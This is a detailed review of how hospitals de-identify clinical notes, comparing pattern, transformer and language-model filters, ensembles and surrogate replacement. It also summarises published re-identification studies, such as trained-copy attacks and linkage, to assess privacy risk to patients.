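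On the test notes, recall across nine types of identifier averaged 90% for Gemini and 81% for DeBERTa. DeBERTa missed more of every type, by four percentage points for dates, seven for patients' names, and ten or more for phone numbers, ages and locations. But DeBERTa can run on an ordinary workstation without sending anything outside the hospital.

It is also much cheaper at scale. Posada and colleagues estimated that running Gemini on all of Stanford's notes, about 158 billion tokens, would cost at least $694,000. Nearly all of this was for output, because they expected the lists of identifiers, labels and confidence scores to be more than three times as long as the notes. Smaller collections are affordable. Palacios and colleagues paid about $0.009 per note for Sonnet, or roughly $9,000 for a million notes.

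A small model trained this way can also inherit the large model's mistakes. Only 67% of Gemini's hospital labels were correct, and only 61% of DeBERTa's. The test may favour language models somewhat, because one of them marked likely identifiers before the human annotators began. Annotators who start from a model's suggestions may be more likely to miss identifiers that the model missed.

### Is the definition the main problem?

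Palacios and colleagues argue that general models fail mostly because their instructions don't define what counts as sensitive, not because the models can't find it. If so, hospitals should work on better instructions instead of better models.

Naming the local categories let Sonnet catch 48 of the 61 local items it had missed, without any change to the model. In the study by Kuo and colleagues, ten examples raised GPT-3.5's F1 from 53% to 83%, almost entirely because it stopped deleting so much harmless text. Its recall hardly changed, so the examples seem to have taught it what to keep.

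The definition of sensitive information can also change how filters compare. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* treated doctors' and clinics' details as harmless in its main test, where Llama's F1 on the referral letters was 85% and ClinicalBERT's was 33%. When the researchers repeated the test on 100 of the letters and counted those details as sensitive, Llama's F1 was 71% and ClinicalBERT's was 63%. Much of ClinicalBERT's low score in the main test came from removing clinic names that other researchers would have wanted removed.

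But only 61 of Sonnet's 211 misses were local identifiers. Almost all of the other 150 were ordinary identifiers, such as names and dates, that the first prompt already covered. If better instructions had recovered all 61 and nothing else, recall would have risen only from 96.0% to 97.2%. Under the original marks, the best models still fully cleaned only about 60% of notes with the third prompt, about the same share as with the first.

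The four best models also tended to miss different identifiers, and only about a fifth of their misses were shared. When one model missed an identifier, another usually found it with the same instructions. The instructions were evidently clear enough in those cases, and the first model overlooked the identifier.

Naming local categories doesn't always work either. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (2026) used a prompt that covered hospital names and abbreviations, departments and rehabilitation centres. GPT-4o still missed 310 of 879 identifiers and raised 4,848 false alarms, so only about one in ten of its redactions was correct. The prompt may have caused some of these errors. It included instructions to replace "entries from electronic health records", which could describe almost anything in a clinical note, and to replace telephone numbers with a placeholder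 that means "pharmacy" in Dutch.

The claim therefore holds best for local identifiers and over-redaction, where a model needs the hospital's own rules to redact correctly. The lack of those rules may account for most of the misses in notes full of local terms, like the ten that Palacios and colleagues marked again. A model usually doesn't need such rules to identify ordinary names and dates but still misses some, so a hospital would need a more accurate model or a second filter that makes different mistakes.

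## Does combining methods beat any one of them?

A hospital can run patterns, a trained model and a language model on the same note, but it then needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. Suppose Carol Huntington's record contains the line "Phone Peter on 555-0142 about Huntington's disease." A set of patterns and name lists flags the number and "Huntington". A trained model flags the number and "Peter", and a language model flags only the number. The hospital could combine these results in four ways:

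- It could remove whatever any detector flags (the union). Both identifiers go, but so does the name of the disease. Recall is at least as high as the best detector's, but the false alarms of all the detectors add up.
- It could require a vote. If two of the three must agree, only the number goes. The name of the disease stays, but so does "Peter". Stricter voting usually raises precision and lowers recall.
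- It could send each kind of identifier to its best detector. If the patterns handle phone numbers and the trained model handles names, the result is correct here. But when the trained model misses a name, no other detector can make up for it.
- It could let one detector veto another. The language model might restore "Huntington" because the next word is "disease", but it might also restore "Peter". A veto can never raise recall. It raises precision if it rejects false alarms more often than real identifiers.

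Horng, Steinkamp and colleagues (2022), in *Ensemble Approaches to Recognize Protected Health Information in Radiology Reports*, tested the first two methods on 1,023 reports. They used deid, Philter and a version of NeuroNER trained on radiology reports:

| Filter | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| deid | 67.6% | 81.7% |
| Philter | 83.0% | 31.2% |
| NeuroNER | 92.6% | 94.5% |
| Any one of the three | 95.7% | 57.5% |
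| At least two | 82.8% | 93.7% |
| All three | 58.5% | 99.2% |

Combining everything the three tools flagged found more identifiers than NeuroNER alone. Requiring at least two tools to agree found fewer, because the two weaker tools could outvote NeuroNER when it was right. The researchers also trained three classifiers to weigh the tools' votes, but none had a higher F1 than NeuroNER.

The single-tool rows and the voting rows can't come from exactly the same count. The union keeps all of Philter's false alarms, so the union's precision could have been at most about 34%. The table therefore shows the direction of each change more reliably than its size.

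### Earlier hybrids

BoB ("best of breed"), a filter for notes from the Veterans Health Administration, combined the flags from several methods and then dropped those it judged to be wrong. *A Hybrid Stepwise Approach for De-identifying Person Names in Clinical Documents* (Ferrández, South and colleagues, 2012) describes the part that finds names. Rules and census lists first flagged every likely name, and a learned model (a CRF) added any others it found. A second learned model then decided which flags to drop. This task was easier to learn from a small training set (225 notes) because the model only had to judge items that were already flagged.

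On 50 test notes containing 422 names, the union had 98.8% recall and 36.0% precision. The veto lowered recall to 97.4% and raised precision to 77.4%, which means roughly 620 fewer false alarms and about six more missed names.

In the 2014 i2b2 contest, the most successful approach was to use rules for some kinds of identifier and CRFs for others, according to *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records*. One team's patterns had a precision of 97.9% but found only 1.6% of identifiers, because they covered only a few standard formats, such as phone numbers and email addresses. Patterns like these are still useful if they are assigned only those formats. But the teams chose which method to use for each kind of identifier mostly by intuition, and a fixed assignment can't adapt to individual cases.

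The same 2020 study tested a more flexible method, in which a classifier chose among the outputs of a CRF, a neural network and a set of learned rules. A program built the rules by starting with a few simple patterns, comparing their output with the correct labels, and adding whichever correction fixed the most errors. Over 43 rounds, the rules' F1 rose from 45.2% to 91.1%.

The rules were still the weakest of the three components. The CRF reached 95.4%, the neural network 96.3%, and all three together 96.8%. Yet removing the rules lowered F1 by 0.34 points, while removing the CRF lowered it by only 0.10. The rules added more than the CRF because their mistakes differed from those of the learned models. For example, both learned models labelled "1739", a measurement of resistance in the blood vessels, as a date, and the rules did not.

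However, the whole gain over the neural network came from precision, which rose from 96.9% to 98.2%. Recall fell from 95.7% to 95.4%, so a hospital mainly worried about leaks would have done slightly better with the neural network alone.

### A 2026 comparison on two kinds of notes

In November 2026, Burkin published a test of a layered filter that includes a language model. The filter runs its detectors in parallel and removes whatever any of them flags. Its recall-first version has three detectors:

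1. Patterns find dates, phone numbers and other identifiers with a regular format.
2. A clinical model, which is a RoBERTa transformer trained on the 2014 contest records, finds names, places and other identifiers.
3. Gemma 4 26B, an open language model that can run on one graphics card, lists the identifiers it finds. Its prompt includes forty short invented notes with the correct answers.

The precision-first version leaves out the clinical model. Burkin compared both versions with five other tools. The two general tools for personal data, GLiNER and OpenAI's Privacy Filter, found the fewest identifiers. The other three were deid, Philter and the Stanford/Penn model, a transformer built for radiology reports.

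The test used 1,307 nursing notes with 889 identifiers and 494 discharge summaries with 29,023. The table gives recall, precision and the number of identifiers missed per 100 documents:

| Filter | Recall, nursing | Precision, nursing | Missed per 100, nursing | Recall, discharge | Precision, discharge | Missed per 100, discharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered, recall first | 98.9% | 54.3% | 0.8 | 95.3% | 95.9% | 278 |
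| Layered, precision first | 96.5% | 83.2% | 2.4 | 94.0% | 99.3% | 353 |
| deid, with local lists | 97.3% | 72.6% | 1.8 | 92.1% | 95.8% | 465 |
| Stanford/Penn | 96.1% | 63.6% | 2.7 | 73.8% | 98.3% | 1,540 |
| Philter | 91.5% | 6.7% | 5.8 | 99.4% | 72.5% | 35 |

On the nursing notes, the recall-first version missed 10 identifiers, deid missed 24 and the Stanford/Penn model missed 35. The lead over deid was 1.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.0 to 3.3, so it could be due to chance. The comparison was hard for the layered filter because deid was developed on these notes. Without its local lists, deid missed 35 identifiers, and the recall-first version had a clear lead.

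The recall-first version's recall was only 3.6 points lower on the discharge summaries, but it left about 360 times as many identifiers in each document. This is because each summary contained about 86 times as many identifiers, and the recall-first version was about four times as likely to miss each one.

Every tool's precision was much higher on the summaries, largely because identifiers were so common there. The recall-first version removed a larger share of the harmless text in the summaries (0.78%, compared with 0.57% in the nursing notes), yet its precision rose from 54% to 96%. Philter is a partial exception because it also removed less of the harmless text in the summaries (2.5%, compared with 7.8% in the nursing notes).

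Philter seems to have leaked the least from the summaries, but Burkin counted an identifier as caught even if only part of it was removed. Philter removed only 83% of the identifying characters, while the recall-first version removed 97% and deleted about a third as much harmless text as Philter did.

### How far to trust the comparison

The identifiers in the discharge summaries were invented. The summaries came from the MIMIC-IV database, where the same blank replaces every real identifier, so Burkin had to work out what each blank stood for and fill it in. Burkin used rules where the context gave a clue, as in "Dr. ___". Burkin then read 100 of the remaining blanks in context, judged that all 100 had been names, and filled each remaining blank with a first name or a surname.

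The recall-first version found 89% of these remaining names, while the Stanford/Penn model found 41%. Both found more than 99% of the other identifiers. Because the remaining names made up 44% of the identifiers in the summaries, they account for nearly all of the recall-first version's 21-point lead over the Stanford/Penn model.

The names may have been easier for the layered filter than real ones would be. Burkin reused clinicians' names and gave each summary a single invented patient identity, which meant that many names were repeated. Once Gemma lists a name, the software removes every occurrence of it from the text Gemma was reading. Deid was also at a disadvantage because its lists rarely contained the invented hospitals and cities. Without these places, the recall-first version's lead over deid shrinks from 3.2 points to about 1.5.

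Burkin is also the study's only author and developed the layered filter, with an AI assistant writing the code. The other tools ran with default or published settings, whereas Burkin had improved the layered filter after studying its errors on a separate half of the nursing notes. The Stanford/Penn model ran without the rules its developers normally combine it with. Burkin chose the main comparisons before the final run, but already knew how the filters had done in earlier tests.

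Other researchers can check the work, since the code is public and both sets of notes are available to approved users. The scoring program also reproduced deid's published results exactly. But all the notes came from one Boston hospital, so the test doesn't show how the layered filter would do elsewhere.

The filter is also slow on long documents. It took 0.4 seconds per nursing note and 7.5 seconds per discharge summary on one workstation, so a million summaries would take about 87 days.

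### Why detectors miss the same identifiers

Burkin also tested the detectors separately on the nursing notes used for development, which contained 844 identifiers:

| Detectors | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Clinical model | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Language model | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Both models | 98.7% | 57.1% |
| Both models and patterns | 98.7% | 56.2% |
| Language model, plus places from the clinical model | 97.9% | 74.7% |

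The language model missed 4.4% of identifiers and the clinical model missed 13.0%. If their misses were independent, the share that both missed would be:

4.4% × 13.0% = 0.6%

That would be about five identifiers. In fact, both models missed 1.3%, or 11 identifiers. The calculation fails because an identifier that one model misses is more likely to be hard for the other too. The correct formula is:

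share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

The clinical model missed 13% of all identifiers but about 30% of the 37 that the language model missed. Twenty-three of those 37 were places, and the clinical model caught 19 of them, probably because its training records had labels for hospitals. It caught only about half of the other 14.

Detectors miss some of the same identifiers because those identifiers are hard for any detector to catch, such as a misspelled surname with no title in front of it or a ward abbreviation that looks like a medical term. Two models trained on similar text can also miss the same things. Mistakes in the gold standard add to the overlap, because when someone has marked a harmless word as a name, every good detector is scored as missing it.

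Eleven misses are too few to measure the overlap precisely, but other studies found the same pattern. In Ferrández and colleagues' study, the union would have missed about two of the 422 names if misses had been independent, but it missed about five. For the three tools that Horng and colleagues combined, the union would have missed 0.4% of identifiers if misses had been independent, but it missed 4.3%. Mismatched counts in that study make this figure rough, but they are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

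Adding the clinical model still recovered 26 of the language model's 37 misses, but it added roughly 20 false alarms for each identifier recovered. Adding only the place names it found recovered 19, with about nine extra false alarms for each. A hospital that wants some of the extra recall without so much over-redaction could therefore use a second detector only for the kinds of identifier that the first tends to miss.

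Adding patterns did not measurably improve detection, because the models had already found almost everything the patterns could find. Burkin kept the patterns because they always give the same result and can search for details from a patient's file, although the test included no such file.

*TIDE 2.0*, published in October 2026, found much the same for its own default filter, which combines a small transformer with patterns. The patterns alone found 42% of identifiers in Stanford notes and 39% in the 2014 contest records, but adding them to the transformer left recall unchanged at 88% and 77%. If the patterns' misses had been independent of the transformer's, recall would have risen to 93% and 86%.

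The transformer's recall on the contest records, which came from a different hospital group, was 29 points lower for phone numbers and 26 points lower for ID numbers. Adding patterns raised recall for ID numbers by only about one point, even though patterns should help most with such identifiers, apparently because they missed many of the same unfamiliar formats. A general set of patterns may therefore help a hospital little unless someone adds the hospital's own formats.

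These recall figures look much worse than Burkin's partly because the scoring was stricter. A detection counted only if it had the right label and closely matched the marked text. When the researchers ignored labels and counted characters, the default filter covered 99% of the identifying text at Stanford and 95% in the contest records.

TIDE 2.0 also stores the identifiers it finds before altering the note, so staff can inspect them first and a hospital can later switch to a better detector without reprocessing its old notes.

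### When one model checks another

A union removes too much text. Burkin tried two ways of having a language model review the flagged items and restore the harmless ones.

In the first, Gemma reviewed its own findings. It received each item in the context of the note, with instructions to keep uncertain ones. Recall fell from 95.7% to 71.1%, while precision rose only from 84.2% to 87.5%. The check discarded about a quarter of the real identifiers, roughly three for every false alarm it removed.

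In the second, Gemma reviewed only the items that the clinical model alone had flagged. Precision rose from 50.8% to 69.5%, but Gemma rejected some real hospital and unit names, and recall fell from 99.1% to 97.9%. After Burkin barred Gemma from rejecting places and organisations, the check removed roughly 310 false alarms and lost only two real identifiers.

The second check probably worked better because few of the items it reviewed were real identifiers. In the separate tests above, only about one in twenty of the items the clinical model added was an identifier, so most of the items that even an unreliable check rejected would be false alarms. By contrast, about five in six of Gemma's own findings were real identifiers.

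The final test fits this explanation. On the nursing notes, adding the limited check raised the recall-first version's precision from 54% to 71% and caused it to miss six more identifiers. On the discharge summaries, where nearly everything flagged was real, adding the check raised precision by less than one point and caused 105 more misses.

Burkin tested self-checking with only one fairly small model, so this doesn't show that every language model is bad at checking its own work. But Palacios and colleagues also found that F1 didn't improve when larger models reviewed their own or each other's redactions.

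*Morpheus*, also from October 2026, tested a different kind of check, which looks for identifiers left in the text after filtering. The main engine combines rules, lists of Greek hospitals and several neural networks. It also has a medical dictionary that can block removals, but the engine still altered 35 of 177 medical terms named after people. A separate guard then scans the filtered text for anything that looks like a phone number, postcode or other identifier with a recognisable format.

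The researchers tested the system on 500 synthetic discharge summaries with 7,937 identifiers. The engine fully removed 96.6% of them, leaving 271 across 210 summaries. The guard flagged only two of the 271.

Most of the leaks were outside the guard's scope, because 199 of them were hospital names or addresses and the guard had no list of hospitals. The researchers left out the list on purpose, since a guard that used the engine's list would have missed the same hospitals. But the guard had no other way to recognise hospitals, so it missed them too. To be useful, a second detector needs its own source of information about the identifiers that the first one misses.

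The guard also missed five of the seven leaks within its scope. Three of the five were street addresses introduced by a label that its address rule didn't include. The engine used the same rule, so both systems missed those addresses.

The two leaks the guard did flag were both complete phone numbers of patients' relatives. The only other complete detail linked to a patient that leaked was a surname. The guard would therefore have stopped two of the three worst leaks if someone had acted on its warnings.

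### What happens when a detector breaks

Every extra detector is another part that can break. If the language model crashes and returns nothing, the software could treat the note as having no identifiers. The other detectors would still run, so the result would look normal. On Burkin's development notes, losing the language model would have cut recall from 98.7% to roughly 87%.

Burkin's filter avoids this by failing closed, which means it returns no text if any detector reports an error. If Gemma's answer is cut off because it is too long, the software resubmits the text in two halves, and it stops if the answer still doesn't fit. This would cause some delays in a hospital. If each of three detectors failed independently on one note in 1,000, the filter would hold back about three notes in 1,000 until someone fixed the problem or ran them again.

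Some faults, such as a software update that changes what a detector finds, may not produce an error message. To catch these, Morpheus processes a fixed test note each time it starts and compares the result with a stored correct version. If the two differ, it holds every document for review.

Failing closed offers no protection when a detector runs normally but misses a name. Morpheus passed its start-up test before the benchmark and still left identifiers in 42% of the summaries.

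## What becomes of the identifiers a filter misses?

An identifier that a filter misses harms the patient only if four things happen in turn:

1. The identifier survives in the released note.
2. A reader recognises it as real.
3. It is specific enough, alone or with the rest of the note, to point to one person.
4. The reader acts on it, for example by telling the patient's employer.

The chance that an identifier leads to harm is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose, using invented figures, that a filter misses 5% of identifiers, readers recognise half of those as real, one in ten of the recognised ones points to a person, and one reader in 100 acts on it. That gives 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 25 cases of harm per million identifiers. The real chances depend on the reader. Someone who intends harm will probably also search harder for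 real names.

Recall measures only the first step. Surrogates affect the second step by making real identifiers harder to recognise. Many leaks stop at the third step, because part of a name or a birth date is usually not enough to identify someone.

### Hiding a real name among invented ones

Suppose another note about Carol Huntington contains these lines:

> Seen by Dr. Osei with her son Peter. Huntington slept badly but her tremor is better. Her sister, Ruth Calder, will drive her home.

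The filter mistakes "Huntington" for the disease and leaves it in. With placeholders, the note becomes:

> Seen by Dr. [DOCTOR] with her son [RELATIVE]. Huntington slept badly but her tremor is better. Her sister, [RELATIVE], will drive her home.

Only one name is left, and it is obviously the patient's. With surrogates, the note becomes:

> Seen by Dr. Marsh with her son David. Huntington slept badly but her tremor is better. Her sister, Ellen Frost, will drive her home.

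The surname is still there, but nothing in these lines distinguishes it from "Marsh" or "Frost". Researchers call this "hiding in plain sight".

Carrell, Malin and colleagues ran a pilot test of the idea in *Hiding in plain sight* (2013). An informatics specialist and two people trained to extract information from medical records read 31 oncology notes and 50 family practice notes. The surrogates hid about 90% of the leaked identifiers from these readers.

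*Enabling Oncology Research Through De-identification*, a presentation by Malin (2014), one of the researchers, gives more detailed results for the oncology notes. The team deliberately weakened the filter, which missed 47 of 323 identifiers on the legal list. One reader marked seven items as real, but none were. The other marked 62, of which six (10%) were real. Random guesses would have been right about 15% of the time.

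But that second reader found four of the six leaked patient names with only 12 guesses. Six names are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the 90% average may overstate how well surrogates protect the identifiers that matter most, because half of the 47 leaks were dates and ages, which are usually less serious leaks than a patient's name.

### Readers who try harder

In 2020, Carrell and colleagues reported a tougher test, in which four readers made a determined effort to find the real identifiers. Two worked at the institution that the notes came from and two were outsiders. On average, they found 27% of the leaks, and 37% of the items they marked were real:

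| Identifier | Leaks found | Marked items that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation names | 45% | 55% |
| Dates | 32% | 26% |
| Doctors' names | 25% | 37% |
| Patients' names | 23% | 57% |
| Ages | 9% | 37% |

Surrogates therefore hid about 73% of the leaks instead of 90%. The insiders found 32% and the outsiders 22%, so familiarity with the institution seems to have helped. Patients' names were fairly well hidden, but when readers marked one as real, they were right more than half the time. That may be accurate enough for someone who can check names against a phone book or social media.

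A French team, Grouin, Griffon and Névéol (2015), also found that inside knowledge helps. In *Is it possible to recover personal health information from an automatically de-identified ...*, they picked 60 hospital documents that their own filter was likely to handle poorly. The filter had 90% recall, and about one in ten of the identifiers in the finished documents was real. Six people spent an average of two hours each looking for the real ones.

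The best reader, who had helped develop the software, found half of the real identifiers, and 62% of the items they marked were real. In one case, knowing the filter's weaknesses misled this reader, who marked a phone number for a patient's husband as real because the filter often missed contact details in that part of a document, but the filter had replaced this one.

The French researchers also tested the third step, by asking the readers to name any patients they could, using whatever tools they had. The readers identified nobody with a search engine or a reverse phone directory. They identified two patients, but only through the hospital's own records system, which an outsider would not have. This is reassuring about casual misuse, though someone with a strong motive might spend much longer than the readers' two hours.

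### Training a copy of the filter

The most successful attack on surrogates so far used a filter to find another filter's mistakes. In 2019, Carrell and colleagues described a hospital that releases 800 outpatient notes after a learned filter has replaced the identifiers it found. The attacker has only the released notes and proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker marks everything that looks like an identifier in half of the notes, whether it is real or invented.
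2. The attacker trains a new filter on those marks.
3. The new filter runs on the other half of the notes.
4. The attacker reads those notes and looks for identifiers that the new filter missed.

An attacker who runs a filter similar to the hospital's will probably detect the surrogates, because every surrogate replaced an identifier that the hospital's filter found. The attacker's filter is also likely to miss the leaked names, since the hospital's filter missed them. The overlap between detectors' misses therefore helps an attacker tell leaked names from surrogates, in addition to limiting the benefit of combining filters.

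The attacker identified 211 of the 310 leaks (68%) but also mistook 191 surrogates for leaks, so each guess was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. If the filter had used placeholders instead of surrogates, the attacker would have needed no training and would have had little doubt about any of the 310.

These results can be combined with a filter's recall. If a leak that nobody spots counts as hidden, then:

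effective recall = 1 − (1 − recall) × share of leaks spotted

| Attack | Leaks spotted | Effective recall if the filter finds 94% | Effective recall if the filter finds 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers in the 2013 pilot | about 10% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Determined readers, 2020 | 27% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| Best reader in the test by Grouin and colleagues | 50% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| Trained copy of the filter, 2019 | 68% | 95.9% | 98.6% |

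*Hiding in plain sight* projected that surrogates could raise filters with 94% to 98% recall to an effective rate above 99%. The projection holds for the pilot's readers, but against a trained copy even the better filter does not exceed 99%. The four tests used different notes and filters, so the ranking of the attacks is only approximate.

Effective recall can also overstate protection, because the names it counts as hidden are still in the file. A better attack may find more of them later, and a hospital can't take back a copy that someone has already downloaded.

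### Why a fixed surrogate can give a name away

In a longer note, Carol's surname might appear six times. If the filter catches five mentions and replaces each with "Pellew", the note will contain five Pellews and one Huntington. All six appear to refer to the same patient, so Huntington is almost certainly the real name.

Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, propose varying the surrogate within a document. Their software can choose a new name for every mention. It can also toss a virtual coin each time, to decide whether to repeat the previous surrogate or choose a new one. This second method is a simple Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state. If the filter misses the third mention, the three methods might give:

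| Mention | Same surrogate | New surrogate each time | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pellew | Pellew | Pellew |
| 2 | Pellew | Frost | Pellew |
| 3 | Huntington | Huntington | Huntington |
| 4 | Pellew | Lind | Reyes |
| 5 | Pellew | Okafor | Reyes |
| 6 | Pellew | Doyle | Reyes |

Under the Markov method, a reader who assumes the most common name is real would choose Reyes. Choosing a new name every time gives less protection, because a real name that the filter misses twice would usually be the only repeated name.

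Osborne and colleagues count a document as leaking only if the real identifiers left in it outnumber the most repeated surrogate. With a fixed surrogate, they count any miss as a leak. The Markov method tolerates more misses in longer documents because they contain longer runs of the same surrogate. For example, 200 mentions of a patient's name would produce about 100 runs, the longest typically about eight mentions long. A filter that missed 1% of the mentions would leave two real ones, well below eight, but a filter that missed 5% would leave ten, and the real name would again be the most common.

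The researchers simulated random misses 1,000 times on 3,617 documents from 165 patients at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. At a miss rate of 0.1%, 27.1% of documents leaked with a fixed surrogate, compared with 0.1% with the Markov method. At a miss rate of 5%, the shares were 94.2% and 57.7%. (The paper's abstract gives the 5% rate as 0.5%, apparently a misprint.) The Markov method therefore helps most when the filter already misses very little.

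These documents were unusually demanding, with an average of 389 identifiers of kinds the researchers considered enough to identify a patient on their own, such as names and record numbers. Discharge summaries from the MIMIC database had about seven, and far fewer of them leaked. Osborne and colleagues also cite a later test by Simancek and Vydiswaran on 400 discharge summaries, in which the average name leakage rate was 13.1% with random replacement and 3.8% with the Markov method.

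The simulation assumes an attacker who only counts names, but an attacker who knows the method could do better. Repeats of a surrogate come one after another, whereas a missed name can turn up in separate parts of a note. The simulation drew on 1,000 surrogates, so in a short note a surrogate would rarely return after another had replaced it, and a name that does return is probably real. The software also treats each document separately, so a surname that recurs across one patient's notes would stand out. Osborne and colleagues say the method still needs testing with human readers and against trained copies and language models.

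### A language model that knows some facts are false

*Man vs the machine in the struggle for effective text anonymisation* (Patsakis and Lykousas, 2023) tested surrogates against GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The researchers used 1,080 short descriptions of 20 celebrities. A filter called Textwash had marked the identifying details, and the researchers replaced these with surrogates, which were invented names, jobs, places and numbers.

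The model named the right celebrity 72.6% of the time when the marked details were deleted, but never when they were replaced with surrogates. With surrogates, it either repeated the invented name or responded that the person could not exist, because the random numbers had produced a married ten-year-old with two children.

The researchers then told the model that personal details might be false and that it should focus on things like careers and achievements. It now named the right person on its first guess in 544 cases (50.4%). They report 69.4% after a second guess, but the 75 extra cases they list would bring the total to only 57.3%.

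This test measures what the remaining text reveals more than whether a model can spot leaked names. Celebrities are also much easier to identify than patients, because the model's training data probably included text about them. But the test shows that surrogates can fail once a reader knows to distrust them, and people who download a research dataset usually know that its names are invented. Current models are far more capable, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to what they could do. As of October 2025, Osborne and colleagues still listed attacks by language models as something to test.

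The example of the married ten-year-old also suggests that careless surrogates can help expose real details. If a reader can tell which details are invented, the ones that fit the story are more likely to be real.

### How realistic should a surrogate be?

Surrogates hide missed identifiers best when they resemble the patient's real details. Grouin and colleagues found that surrogate place names hid real ones better when they came from the same part of France. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* (Callahan, Ashley and colleagues, 2023) describes Stanford's research database, which replaced names with others of the same gender but did not match ethnicity. A Vietnamese surname that the filter missed could then stand out in a note full of English ones, particularly if the note mentions a Vietnamese interpreter. Xiao and colleagues found that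 many filters miss names associated with Asian people more often than other names, so these patients' names could be both more likely to be missed and easier to spot afterward.

However, realistic local details are more likely to match a real local person. Farrow, Wilde and colleagues measured this risk in Scotland in *Use of "Hidden in Plain Sight" de-identification methodology in electronic healthcare data* (2022). They replaced details such as names, birth dates and postcodes in the records of 169,964 patients and compared the replacements with the details of real patients in the same region. They found 94 possible matches, or 0.06%. Of these, 85 matched on gender, birth date and postcode, and only three on first name, surname and birth date.

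A match like this could attach one patient's diagnosis to a neighbour who never had it. The rate is low, but the test used database fields instead of notes. It also didn't measure how many real identifiers the filter missed or whether readers could spot them. The software by Osborne and colleagues puts a warning at the top of each document that the identifying details are synthetic, to reduce the legal risk from chance matches.

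### False facts and hidden failures

Researchers can mistake a surrogate for a real detail, whereas a placeholder shows that something is missing. If a hospital changes Carol's home from Eastmere to Oakhurst in her record, a researcher studying local pollution would place her in the wrong town. The hospital can limit such errors by documenting which kinds of detail it has changed, and by shifting all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, as Stanford does.

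Surrogates also make false alarms more harmful. Suppose the filter mistakes Carol's tremor score of "3/10" for 10 March. A placeholder would leave an obvious gap, but moving the "date" by 76 days, as in the first example note, gives "5/25", which looks like a score on a different scale. Similarly, the filter could change "Huntington's disease" to "Pellew's disease", which a reader might take for a rare condition.

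Shifting every date in a record by the same amount can expose the real dates. Grouin and colleagues' filter sometimes shifted the dates of legal procedures quoted in a record. A reader who knows the true date of one such procedure can work out the shift and reverse it for every date in the record.

Surrogates may also change the output of software that processes the notes. In one test by Osborne and colleagues, a program that searches for genetic markers gave different results for five of 144 documents. In a psychiatry note, changing the hospital abbreviation before "ER" apparently made the program read "ER" as estrogen receptor instead of emergency room. A newer model trained for the task did about equally well with every replacement method, even when it had to determine whether a condition belonged to the patient or to someone else. A human reader might find it harder to follow a patient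 whose name keeps changing.

The last drawback is that surrogates also hide leaks from honest readers. Ford and colleagues note that approved researchers usually have to report any identifier they find, so that the data team can investigate and fix the problem. A researcher who reads "Huntington slept badly" among surrogates has no reason to report it, and the filter may keep making the same mistake.

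*Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* recommends surrogates partly because they give the hospital "plausible deniability" about any particular record. This protects a patient when a stranger claims to have found her name. But if the patient finds her own name in a released note, the hospital could just as easily tell her it is a coincidence.

A hospital can avoid some of this by internally checking a version with placeholders, which make leaks easy to see, and releasing only the version with surrogates. It should report the recall from the internal check, since effective recall depends on how hard the attacker tries. Stanford combines surrogates with manual checks of the filter's results and restricted access. Researchers must complete privacy training and sign an agreement not to re-identify patients or share the data. The agreement is aimed at the fourth step,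 although it can't stop someone willing to break it.

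## Can patients be re-identified when every listed identifier is gone?

A note can meet every requirement of Safe Harbor and still describe only one person. The usual way to identify that person is linkage, matching details in the de-identified record with the same details in a source that includes names.

Suppose a filter cleaned the first note about Carol Huntington perfectly. A stranger reads it and then finds a 2019 newspaper article about a lighthouse keeper's retirement. The counts below are for an imaginary state with five million people:

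| Detail | De-identified note | Newspaper article | People who still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | "her son" | "Mrs. Huntington" | 2,500,000 |
| Age | 67 in 2023 | 63 in 2019 | 30,000 |
| Job | Retired lighthouse keeper | Retiring lighthouse keeper | 2 |
| Family | Lives with her son | Will share a house with her son | 1 |
| Name | [PATIENT] | Carol Huntington | |
| Health | Tremor, genetic test for Huntington's disease | Not mentioned | |

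The stranger gets the name from the article and the medical history from the note. The match is reliable only because the details are rare in the whole state. If two women fit the details and only one was a patient, the stranger could easily name the wrong one.

Clinical notes contain many such details. In *Beyond De-Identification*, Baroud, Raithel and colleagues (2025) marked every indirect identifier in 100 already de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. They found 6,199, or about 62 per summary. Most were times, ages, hospital units or staff roles, which would help few outsiders. The other 772 covered things like family, appearance, habits, jobs and the circumstances of an injury. A witness to a car crash might recognise the patient from such details, and anyone could search for news reports about the crash.

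These details are also hard to filter. A model that Baroud and colleagues trained on the summaries found 93% of indirect identifiers overall but only 23% of the circumstances, which vary much more in wording than dates do. The researchers' counts show how much material an attacker would have, but they did not try to identify anyone, so the study does not measure how often an attack would work.

### The older evidence

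In the mid-1990s, a Massachusetts agency released hospital records of state employees without their names but with their sex, birth date and ZIP code. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and used it to find the governor's record. She later estimated that the combination of these three details is unique for 87% of the US population. Safe Harbor's limits on dates and ZIP codes would now prevent this attack.

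Sweeney also tried to match 81 news stories about people in hospital with a file of hospital stays in Washington State that had no names but included ZIP codes. Of these stories, 35 (43%) each matched exactly one record. The 43% is a share of news stories rather than of all patients, most of whom never appear in the news.

El Emam and colleagues reviewed the published re-identification attacks in 2011. According to Ford and colleagues, the review found only six on health data, none of which involved clinical text. Researchers had carried out most of them to show that re-identification was possible. Only one of the six used data that met a recognised standard such as Safe Harbor. Kwok and Lafky ran that test for the US government and re-identified two of about 15,000 patients, a rate of 0.00013.

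The Washington and government test results differ so much partly because the Washington file contained more detail. Sweeney also started with people whose hospital stays were already public, while Kwok and Lafky counted everyone in the dataset.

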